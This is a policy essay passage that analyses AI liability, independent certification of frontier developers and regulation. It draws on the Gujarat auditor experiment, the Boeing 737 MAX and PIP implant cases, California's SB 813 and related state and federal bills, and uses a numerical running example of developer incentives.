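AI developers are already choosing and paying some of their evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it said that the money should come from a shared fund or the government, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture is big enough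 to survive losing one client, so it may be freer to criticise Anthropic than a small evaluator, but it would still have little to gain from a finding that embarrassed a major supplier.

Things other than money can also compromise an evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

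METR has nevertheless been willing to criticise Anthropic in public. Besides the October review, METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic report hadn't adequately supported its conclusions about automated research. But METR was giving an opinion, and Anthropic lost no legal protection as a result. An evaluator would face much more pressure if an unfavourable finding could cost its client billions of dollars in court.

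### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence about this conflict of interest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Some highly polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

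- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff returned to some of the factories and repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements, a process called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was well above it. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did.

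The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. Many auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that incentives, rather than a few dishonest auditors, caused the false reports.

The factories' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This matters for premise 5 because it shows that more truthful reports can change what companies do, as well as what regulators know.

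The experiment changed all four things together, so it can't show how much each one mattered. How well the results would carry over to AI is also uncertain. A second engineer can check whether the first engineer lied by taking another reading in the same chimney with the same instrument. Someone could similarly check whether a developer had tested a model before releasing it, or repeat the test. But if a certifier reported a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, nobody could measure the risk again to find out whether it was really 0.6%.

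Gujarat's factories also had to accept an audit, and the regulator could punish them for breaking the limits. In the voluntary AI schemes, a developer that expected a strict certifier could go without a certificate and face the ordinary risk of lawsuits.

### Two failures of certification

The Federal Aviation Administration has to certify aircraft designs in the United States, but it lets some of the manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing's employees did this for the 737 MAX, which had new software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

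The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found serious failures by both Boeing and the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the plane's flight-control software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees whose job was to represent the FAA knew of this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees in this role, 39% of respondents reported feeling undue pressure.

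Boeing bore most of the legal consequences. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about the software. That sum included $500 million for the victims' families, most of whom also settled lawsuits against the company. The government is much harder to sue. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that people couldn't sue it over the FAA's choices about how thoroughly to check an aircraft. The families could still recover money from Boeing because certification hadn't protected it from lawsuits. If a law gave certified AI developers a complete defence, victims couldn't recover money from them by suing.

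The outside certifier of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) failed for a different reason. PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind, and about 300,000 women around the world received its implants. European law required a private body to approve the company's quality system, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never tested the implants or examined PIP's business records, which could have shown that the company was buying too little of the approved silicone. French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010.

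PIP went bankrupt, and a French court sent its founder to prison for fraud. Many victims then sued TÜV Rheinland. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the European Union's highest court ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but it had to act if there were signs that something was wrong. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim. But in 2021 a Paris appeals court held TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by about 2,700 women.

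TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's process without checking what was in the implants. An AI certifier could make the same mistake by reading a developer's safety plan without testing its models. Europe's newer medical device rules require certifiers to visit manufacturers unannounced and test samples of their devices, and AI certifiers could do both.

### A regulated market for certifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a way for certifiers to compete without a race to the lowest standard. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they suggest that the government license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. The private regulators would compete to find the cheapest and most effective ways of achieving them, and the government would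 take away the licence of any that failed.

This would work well for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to count. For catastrophes, the government would have no result to measure until it was too late. It could set targets for near misses, or for how quickly a developer contains a runaway agent in a drill, but it would have to know that meeting those targets made a catastrophe less likely.

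How the government pays private regulators matters too. Bova and colleagues (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a market like this and warn against rewarding regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies would then adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators were looking, and regulators would have less reason to develop better tests. The paper recommends paying regulators unless the government discovers that they missed something they should have found, which again requires someone to check the regulators' work.

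### Changing who chooses and who pays

Anthropic supports a shared or government fund for evaluators, along with a possible licensing system, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Developers could each pay a fee into the fund, which would pay the certifiers. But if developers chose their own certifiers, certifiers would still need to please them to get work. Under Gujarat's new system, the audited firms neither chose nor paid their auditors.

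Random assignment would be harder for AI because only a few organisations understand frontier models, and some of them have ties to particular developers. With only two qualified certifiers, a developer would have a good idea of whom it might get and what they usually look for. An agency could still rotate assignments and leave out any certifier with a conflict of interest. A certifier would also see several rivals' secrets, so it would need strict confidentiality rules. This doesn't seem impossible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the same assessment of the AI agents they use internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

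### Licences and liability for certifiers

The threat of losing a licence works best when someone regularly checks the certifier's work. In the earlier example, the certifier earned $10 million a year from a careless developer and had a business worth $500 million. Suppose it also has $100 million in other assets. The table compares its expected loss from granting a false certificate under different rules.

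| Consequence for the certifier | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses its business after a catastrophe | 0.6% | $500 million | $3 million |
| Loses its business and pays damages after a catastrophe | 0.6% | $600 million | $3.6 million |
| Loses its licence after a back-check | 20% | $500 million | $100 million |

The last row assumes that the government checks one certificate in five and recognizes every false one it checks. It could recognize a false certificate if the certificate said that precaution A was in place, but not if it only gave a probability of catastrophe. The government would also have to be willing to close the certifier, which might be difficult if there were no other certifier.

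A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would let a government centre license auditors of frontier developers, set rules about conflicts of interest and revoke licences. The 2026 version of California's SB 813 lists dishonest reports and conflicts of interest among the grounds for suspending an auditor. The 2025 version would have let the state revoke a certifier's status after a certified model had caused significant harm, which would be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

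Making certifiers pay damages has little effect in the table because they run out of money long before paying for a catastrophe. The certifier would need almost $1.2 billion in other assets before the threat of a lawsuit outweighed its $10 million fee. This is the same judgment-proof problem that developers have, and it is probably worse for certifiers because they are usually much smaller. Compulsory insurance could help, but the insurer would then have to judge the quality of the certifier's work.

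Liability could do more for smaller harms. American courts have sometimes let injured people sue a company that endorsed someone else's product. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California appeals court ruled that she could sue the publisher for endorsing the shoes carelessly. Someone hurt by a certified AI agent might make a similar argument, though they would have to show what a competent certifier would have noticed. This would be fairly easy if the certifier had never tested the agent, and very hard if experts disagreed about which tests to use.

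The threat of lawsuits might also drive away the best certifiers. A single case could bankrupt a nonprofit with a few dozen staff, while a large consulting firm could pay lawyers and word its certificates so cautiously that they meant very little. A legislature could reduce this problem by capping certifiers' liability, except when they knowingly grant a false certificate.

### Publishing the evidence

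Cotra also suggests keeping a check on evaluators by publishing as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge whether an evaluator had done a good job, and developers would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Companies could also learn each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which might eventually produce the standards that certifiers need.

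Developers have good reasons to keep some of this evidence secret, since it could help competitors or criminals. In METR's November 2026 assessment, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers know what is missing but have to trust METR's judgment of it.

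## What legal protection certification should earn

Premise 6 is that legal protection attracts developers to certification without reducing their care by more than certification increases it. This is possible but hard to arrange. Complete immunity can make a developer safer if the developer has too little money for liability to work well and the certifier's standard is good. But liability already gives a developer that could pay for a catastrophe good reason to be careful, and immunity removes that reason. Weaker protection reduces care less, but it may not attract the developers that most need checking. California considered both complete immunity and weaker protection, but the certification law it passed in September 2026 offers neither.

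### Immunity in the running example

Suppose a certifier's standard requires precaution A but not precaution B, perhaps because B is something outsiders can't easily check, such as how closely engineers read their test results. Suppose also that certification is free, that certified developers are completely immune from lawsuits, and that uncertified developers are strictly liable.

If the developer with $20 billion stays uncertified, it takes only B and expects to pay $180 million a year, including damages. If it certifies, it has to spend $150 million on A but owes no damages, so it certifies. It also drops B, because the $60 million spent on B would no longer save it anything. The yearly chance of a catastrophe falls from 0.6% to 0.5%.

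A costs $90 million a year more than B but prevents only $50 million more in expected harm. If the catastrophe happens anyway, the victims get nothing from the developer, whereas under liability alone they would have shared its $20 billion.

The improvement also depends on the standard. If A reduced the risk by only 0.3 percentage points, the developer would still certify, because an immune developer considers only A's cost. The yearly risk would then be 0.7%, higher than under liability alone.

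For a developer with $50 billion, immunity does much more harm. Under liability alone, it takes both precautions, which leaves a risk of 0.1%. Certifying would save it $110 million a year, so it would certify and drop precaution B, raising the risk to 0.5%.

The table also includes two other rules. One halves the victims' chance of winning in court if the developer is certified. The other requires all developers to be certified but leaves them fully liable.

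| Legal rule | Developer with $20 billion | Developer with $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Liability without certificates | Takes B, 0.6% risk | Takes A and B, 0.1% risk |
| Certificate gives full immunity | Certifies and takes A, 0.5% risk | Certifies and takes A, 0.5% risk |
| Certificate halves victims' chance of winning | Doesn't certify and takes B, 0.6% risk | Certifies and takes A and B, 0.1% risk |
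| Certificate is compulsory and liability stays | Takes A and B, 0.1% risk | Takes A and B, 0.1% risk |

If a certificate only halves the victims' chance of winning, the developer with $20 billion won't certify, because it would pay at least $200 million a year with a certificate and $180 million without one. The developer with $50 billion does certify, but it was already careful and takes the same precautions as before, so the certificate only saves it $25 million. Halving the award instead would do nothing for the developer with $20 billion, because a $25 billion judgment would still bankrupt it.

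Compulsory certification works better here because the developer with $20 billion has to take A anyway. Adding B then costs it $60 million and saves it $80 million in expected damages. But the developer's total cost would be $230 million, which is all the system earns, so it might not run the system.

In this example, full immunity lowers the risk only for developers with assets between $15 billion and $30 billion. A poorer developer wouldn't spend $150 million a year on precaution A to avoid lawsuits that cost it less. A richer one would have taken both precautions without immunity. Under a negligence rule, the upper limit would be $25 billion.

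Raising the standard doesn't solve the problem. Immunity is worth at most $180 million a year to the developer with $20 billion, so a certifier in a voluntary scheme can't require care that costs more than that. If it required both A and B, certification would cost $210 million, and the developer would rather face lawsuits.

### How California's bill lost its legal protection

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 offered almost complete immunity. The state's attorney general would approve private certifiers, and an AI system's certification by one of them before the harm occurred would be an affirmative defense to any claim for injury or property damage, unless the defendant caused the harm intentionally.

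The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become a certifier. A group of academics and other AI experts wrote in support of the bill, arguing that AI changes too fast for ordinary government agencies and that independent experts could keep safety standards up to date without holding back innovation. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, also wanted outside experts to write standards that could adapt to the technology.

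The California Senate Judiciary Committee liked the idea of independent checks but objected to the legal defense that SB 813 would grant in return for certification. It pointed out that the defense would protect businesses using a certified system as well as the developer. A company could notice serious faults in certified self-driving software, put its cars on the road anyway and owe nothing to the family of a pedestrian the cars killed. The committee compared the bill with SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. It said SB 1047 would have set a minimum level of safety, whereas SB 813 would in effect set a maximum, because developers would do just enough to stay certified.

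The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that good standards don't need a special defense. A company that met them could already tell the jury so, and the jury could decide that the company had been careful. The defense would therefore matter mainly when the standards were poor. This is a good argument if juries can recognise a good standard. If they can't, a careful developer might lose in court despite meeting one.

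Industry groups opposed the bill too, even though it offered their members near-immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were undefined, and that the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the state to rely on established international standards bodies. Both groups worried that industry would be shut out of the certifiers' work. Most of these groups' members don't build frontier models, so their opposition is weak evidence about what OpenAI or Google would have done. But it suggests that a generous legal reward may not win companies' support if they distrust the people who will judge them.

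At a hearing in April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. The bill would no longer protect other businesses, and a victim could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. A victim who could show that the developer had skipped B would be in much the same position as before. The committee approved the bill 10 to 0, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

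The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the presumption was gone by January 2026. The bill now proposed a state commission to oversee the certifiers. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection announced an amendment that would make an audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its power to write safety standards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amended bill on 9 September.

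### What the California law does

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the bill's final text, which contains no immunity and no presumption. Nobody has to hire a certifier. A state agency has until January 2028 to decide how certifiers can qualify as independent verification organizations and when they should lose that status. Certifiers can take money from the companies they assess as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but developers can still choose whichever certifier they expect to be lenient.

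The law affects lawsuits, although the official summary doesn't mention this. If an auditor followed a standard identified under the law, that is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. A jury can therefore weigh an audit as evidence of care, which the Consumer Attorneys said courts already allowed. The clause might still stop a judge from excluding an audit.

The clause applies to any completed audit, whether or not the system did well. A victim could presumably use a critical audit against the developer, so a developer with something to hide has a reason not to commission one. The audits the law covers examine a company's internal controls for complying with state law. They are therefore evidence about the company's process and could show little about the probability of a catastrophe.

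The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for business software companies, complained in *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) that the clause left unclear who would identify the standards and how a court would know which one applied. It also feared that companies would feel obliged to get audits as a defence against future lawsuits. It asked the legislature to prevent plaintiffs from using the lack of an audit as proof of negligence, but the legislature didn't add that protection.

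Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors can sell the audits the law covers. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

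### Whether immunity ends vigilance

A certified developer may stop looking for dangers that its certifier hasn't noticed. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "check-the-box" approach in which developers would have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required. It thought the incentive would be even worse for businesses using a certified system. They would lose their protection only if they caused harm intentionally, so they might avoid examining the system in case they found a problem.

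A coalition of consumer and children's groups gave the committee an extreme example in which an armed drone controlled by a certified AI system accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. Under the March 2025 version, the developer would have been immune even if its certifier had already started to withdraw the certificate.

In the running example, the developer first shows this loss of vigilance when it drops B. It would also respond more slowly to new discoveries. Suppose that six months after certification, researchers find another precaution that costs $10 million a year and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. A developer that had $20 billion and could still be sued would adopt it, because it would save $20 million in expected damages. An immune developer would save nothing, so it would wait until its certifier required the precaution. With annual audits, this might take months, during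 which AI models could become much more capable.

The certifier could speed this up by threatening to withdraw the certificate, but the certificate saves this developer only $30 million a year ($180 million minus $150 million). The developer would spend $10 million on the new precaution to stay certified, but it would give up the certificate rather than spend $60 million on B. The certifier would also have to discover each new precaution itself, since the developer would have no legal incentive to look for any.

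Legal protection could arguably also make developers more vigilant. If a developer could keep its immunity by telling the certifier about a flaw, it would no longer need to avoid tests for fear of creating evidence against itself. The certifier would then have to make the developer fix any flaws the tests revealed. In the earlier example of a hidden flaw, the fix cost $500 million, while a developer that hadn't tested expected to pay only $300 million in damages. A developer that expected its certifier to insist on the fix would do better to stay uncertified and not test. Immunity is therefore most likely to encourage honesty about flaws that are cheap to fix.

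### Why a developer might certify without protection

California must now rely on developers to volunteer for reasons other than legal protection. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the new system a "voluntary flexible framework".

One reason to get certified is that customers may trust a certified developer more. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought that trust among consumers, businesses and government buyers might be enough of a reward. That trust would probably be most valuable in sales to banks, hospitals and other heavily regulated customers. But as with other safety features, customers will mainly pay for protection from failures that would hurt them. California's agency must also publish a statement that it isn't endorsing any AI system, which may make the certificate less impressive.

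Developers might also want an audit ready in case someone sues, as the Business Software Alliance predicted. Others may be preparing for compulsory audits. Illinois already requires them, and Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

These rewards have an advantage over immunity because they leave the threat of lawsuits in place. In the running example, a certified developer with $20 billion and no legal protection would take both precautions at a total cost of $230 million a year, which is $50 million more than it would pay without a certificate. If certification brought in more than $50 million a year from customers, the developer would certify and the risk would fall to 0.1%, compared with 0.5% under full immunity.

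A government could provide the same reward by buying only from certified developers, or by paying them directly. A payment of slightly over $50 million a year would reduce society's total cost by $100 million, from $360 million to $260 million. Taxpayers might object to paying a rich company to be careful, but immunity also costs the public money because future victims bear their own losses.

### Dean Ball's proposal

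*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a narrower form of immunity. A government commission would license several private certifiers, which would compete for clients and audit each developer once a year. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its certifier found that it wasn't following the rules. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper, but he presented the views as his own.

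Ball's proposal would affect the three invented cases differently. In the weapon case, the victims' families would lose their claim if the developer was certified and had been only ordinarily careless. The victims of the rogue agent could probably still sue, because the business that used the agent didn't misuse it. Ball also wants developers to remain liable if a model they use internally escapes and hurts people. The theft is harder to classify, because he sometimes describes the protection as covering misuse by anyone other than the developer and sometimes as covering misuse by users.

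Ball mainly argues that AI will be a basic technology that most of the economy depends on, like electricity or the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. Ball imagines a world of apelike humans in which someone discovers a spring whose water gives people full human intelligence, and starts selling the water. If the seller had to pay for everything people later did with their intelligence, nobody could afford to sell it.

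Negligence law doesn't go nearly that far, since the seller would pay only for harm that it carelessly caused and could have foreseen. Ball replies that foreseeability would be a poor limit because almost any human action is a foreseeable use of intelligence. But plaintiffs would still have to show that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution. A phone company also has no practical way to check every call for fraud, whereas Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks that only a frontier developer can lead. His scheme is voluntary, but many of the industries with this kind of protection are, as he acknowledges, among the most heavily regulated in the country.

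Ball also has more practical objections to lawsuits. The first detailed safety rules for AI might come from judges and juries with no technical knowledge, in whatever order people happened to sue. Plaintiffs would also tend to choose the richest defendant. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up sold to Western customers, using models from Anthropic and Alibaba. If Manus hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm. These concerns are reasonable, but a certificate could address them by giving courts a better standard to apply, without giving the developer immunity.

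To stop certifiers from competing to be lenient, Ball proposes letting the government revoke a certifier's licence if a developer causes a major harm after a careless audit. Every developer the certifier had certified would then lose its immunity, so developers would have a reason to avoid certifiers with a reputation for being lax. But the government might hesitate to remove protection from several large companies at once, and developers might not know that a certifier was lax until after a catastrophe.

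A developer will choose whichever of certification and ordinary liability costs it less, although Ball sees the choice as a market test of which works better. In the running example, the developer with $50 billion would eagerly choose immunity, even though the risk of a catastrophe would become five times as high. The number of developers that sign up can therefore show that the reward is large enough, but not that the scheme makes anyone safer.

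He suggests one variation that could fit premise 6 much better. The immunity might cover only smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage. Above that limit, the developer would have only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. With no protection above it, a developer in the running example would still fear a $50 billion judgment, so it would keep B. The developer with $20 billion would certify if certification saved it more than $50 million a year in smaller lawsuits, and the risk would fall to 0.1%.

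The drawback is that this rule could protect developers from lawsuits over near misses, which are smaller incidents. A system that deceived patients into joining a drug trial might do $100 million of harm, and a certified developer could escape the lawsuit if the law treated the deception as misuse by a customer. Weil's plan to deter catastrophes through punitive damages for near misses would then apply to fewer cases, and developers would have less reason to prevent ordinary harm. Ball also mentions the practical problem that a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before a court had heard the case.

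### Bills in other states and in Congress

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* and the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) resemble the early versions of SB 813. The federal RISE Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would instead protect developers that publish information about their models, with no certifier involved.

| Bill | What the developer must do | Protection | When a victim can still win |
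|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio HB 628 | Have a licensed certifier verify the system for a particular risk | Presumption against liability for harm from that risk | With strong proof that listed misconduct caused the injury |
| Minnesota SF 4636 | The same | The same | Not specified |
| RISE Act | Publish documents about the model and its known limits, and keep them up to date | Immunity for errors when professionals use the model to serve clients | If the developer was reckless or acted wilfully, or if out-of-date documents caused the harm |
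| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report | Immunity for "critical harms" | If the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly |

Ohio's presumption is far stronger than the one California considered in April 2025, although both bills call their presumptions "rebuttable". To overcome it, a victim in Ohio would need clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". The evidence would also have to show specific misconduct, such as recklessness, lying to the certifier or failing to make a correction the certifier had ordered, and ordinary carelessness would not count. In the running example, if a developer took A, dealt honestly with its certifier and skipped B, the presumption would probably protect it as well as full immunity would.

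The Ohio bill answers some objections to immunity. Verification for cyberattacks wouldn't protect a developer whose model helped someone make a pathogen. A developer could also lose its protection by failing to tell the certifier about a newly discovered risk or a known weakness in its safeguards. This discourages developers from hiding problems, but a developer that never looks for problems has nothing to report. The certifier would have to make developers look for them, and the bill requires every certifier to have a plan for continued monitoring.

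Fathom and Gillian Hadfield, who developed the idea of regulatory markets with Clark, testified for the Ohio bill in March 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026). The bill was still in a House committee in May. Minnesota's bill, also from March 2026, uses almost the same conditions as Ohio's but doesn't specify what evidence would overcome the presumption. The courts would have to decide that, so the protection could be almost worthless or close to immunity.

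The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covers mistakes a model makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify for protection, a developer must publish the model's specification and a technical description called a model card, and must explain to professionals how the model can fail. It must update these documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new kind of failure. These disclosures would help a doctor decide when to trust the model, but the Act has little to do with catastrophes. It would do nothing to help someone who caught an engineered disease, though it wouldn't stop that person from suing unless the disease resulted from professional work for a client.

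Illinois's SB 3444 is the most worrying of these bills because its immunity applies specifically to catastrophes. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill's "critical harms" include at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, and the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer could escape liability for a disaster while remaining liable for a smaller accident, which is the opposite of Ball's suggestion to limit immunity to smaller incidents.

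The developer would earn this protection mainly by publishing documents, and nobody would have to check whether its safety plan was adequate. The developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency, which might involve more scrutiny.

In the running example, publishing a plan would cost almost nothing, so a developer would take only the precautions it needed to avoid being found reckless. If B alone was enough for that, the developer with $20 billion would change nothing. The developer with $50 billion would drop A, and its yearly risk would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. If a court wouldn't find a developer reckless for taking neither precaution, both developers would take neither, and the risk would be 1%.

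OpenAI supported SB 3444, while Anthropic backed a rival bill that would require public safety plans and incident reports. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass because its approach to corporate liability was so weak. On 22 May 2026 the Illinois Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee (Illinois General Assembly). By 27 May the legislature had passed the bill requiring annual audits of large frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported it, so at least some of the largest developers will accept outside checks without immunity in return.

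## Liability compared with licensing and mandatory audits

Premise 7 is that liability combined with voluntary certification beats the available alternatives. The strongest alternative is probably to require audits of every frontier developer while leaving victims free to sue. This avoids the main difficulty with premise 6, because the government doesn't have to weaken liability to persuade developers to take part. Illinois has passed a law of this kind, but its auditors will mostly check whether developers follow plans they wrote themselves. Some federal proposals go further by letting the government stop a dangerous model.

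### Four tests for choosing between liability and regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two approaches by asking whether companies or the government know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm it might do, whether it might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies know more than the government, because it lets them choose the precautions. Frontier developers do know more about their own models, but this advantage is limited because they don't know the probability of a catastrophe either. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives another reason to doubt detailed rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He warns that requirements that matter very little can take up 95% of a company's compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are left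 out. He says this has happened several times with Anthropic's own voluntary rules, which are much easier to change than a law.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when a developer couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. In the running example, an AI system starts with a 1% yearly chance of causing $50 billion of harm, and a developer with only $20 billion skips precaution A because it couldn't pay the full damages. A regulator could require A regardless of how much money the developer had.

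Regulation also works better than liability when companies might escape being sued. The families in the weapon case might never find out which model the attacker used. An inspector could notice a missing safeguard before anyone was hurt, and wouldn't have to prove that it caused a particular death.

Liability often costs less to run than inspections, because courts act only after an accident, whereas inspectors have to visit careful companies too. Frontier AI is unusual because there are so few developers to inspect. A federal draft from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for the centre that licenses auditors, which also has other jobs. Split equally among five developers, that is $20 million each. Requiring the developer with $20 billion to add A to B would be worth $100 million a year to society after paying for A. Subtracting the $20 million leaves $80 million a year, which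 is plenty to cover the audits themselves.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) concludes that it is usually best to use both liability and regulation, because regulators know too little to set the right rules and the threat of lawsuits is too weak when companies can escape them or can't pay. Combining compulsory certification with full liability helped in the running example, because the certifier made the developer with $20 billion take A and the threat of damages made it add B.

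### Which should do most of the work

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued in a 2024 article that tort law should have an important but secondary role, mostly filling gaps until the government had proper regulation in place. Weil replied that liability should be the main tool, with regulation filling the gaps.

They doubted that tort law could deal with very large harms, and Weil answered with his plan for punitive damages after near misses. They also worried that judges would change the law too slowly. Weil agrees that courts might take too long, and wants legislatures to write the liability rules early so that developers would know what they might owe before anyone had won a case.

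They also worried that irrational developers would proceed however much they might owe. Weil would require developers to buy insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could release its model only if it found an affordable policy or persuaded investors to put up the money instead. He admits that this is "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. It is quite close to a licence, with an insurer deciding instead of an official. Since Trout expects that no private insurer would sell a developer more than about $500 million of catastrophe cover, the government might still have to decide.

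They disagree more about information. Weil argues that regulators also have to estimate the risk of catastrophe to tell which precautions are worth their cost, and that a jury would at least have seen how a particular system failed. This is partly right, but a regulator often needs a less exact answer. Precaution B costs $60 million a year, so it is worth requiring if it reduces the chance of a $50 billion disaster by more than 0.12 percentage points. The regulator doesn't have to know whether the true reduction is 0.2 or 0.4 points, whereas a jury calculating punitive damages needs a specific estimate of the risk, because doubling the estimate doubles the award.

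Weil's best argument is that strict liability gives companies a reason to develop new precautions. Regulation can make them adopt well-established practices, but it gives them little reason to look for better ones. He notes that van der Merwe and colleagues accept that negligence liability doesn't give them that reason either. This matters a lot if nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe. It is less clear how strongly developers would respond to strict liability, because studies of planes, cars and vaccines mostly didn't find that stricter liability made products safer.

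They also differ over the Price-Anderson Act, which van der Merwe and colleagues suggested as a possible model. The Act required nuclear operators to buy insurance, but it also limited what they could owe. Weil thinks a limit is tolerable for nuclear plants because regulators know how to make them safe. For AI, he wants developers or their insurers to bear the whole risk. In the running example, a $20 billion limit would make a developer with $50 billion behave like one with $20 billion and drop A unless a regulator required it.

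Even Weil would use regulation for some dangers. For example, a developer may be unable to keep out hackers working for a foreign government, so Weil suggests security rules and direct government help.

Van der Merwe and colleagues expected tort law to matter most before regulation arrived. Regulation has come slowly, and as of late 2026 American developers don't need anyone's approval to release a model, so much of the job of reducing risk falls to tort law.

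### Lost innovation and legal costs

Dean Ball, whose certification scheme would protect developers from lawsuits over misuse, thinks liability could do serious economic damage. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he points out that COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers and social media all had some protection from liability. He fears that exposing software companies to liability could halt two decades of growth.

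These examples show that innovation often happens where liability is limited, but not that the limits caused it. Some of the industries are also regulated. For example, regulators check vaccines before doctors can use them, and an American rocket company needs a government licence to launch. The examples therefore give some reason to consider replacing liability with regulation, but little reason to have neither.

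In 2024, Weil had already answered the general argument that liability would slow innovation. He thinks that strict liability, properly applied, would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their expected benefits, and that regulation would slow innovation at least as much for the same improvement in safety. His argument is strongest if the government separately rewards benefits that developers can't charge for.

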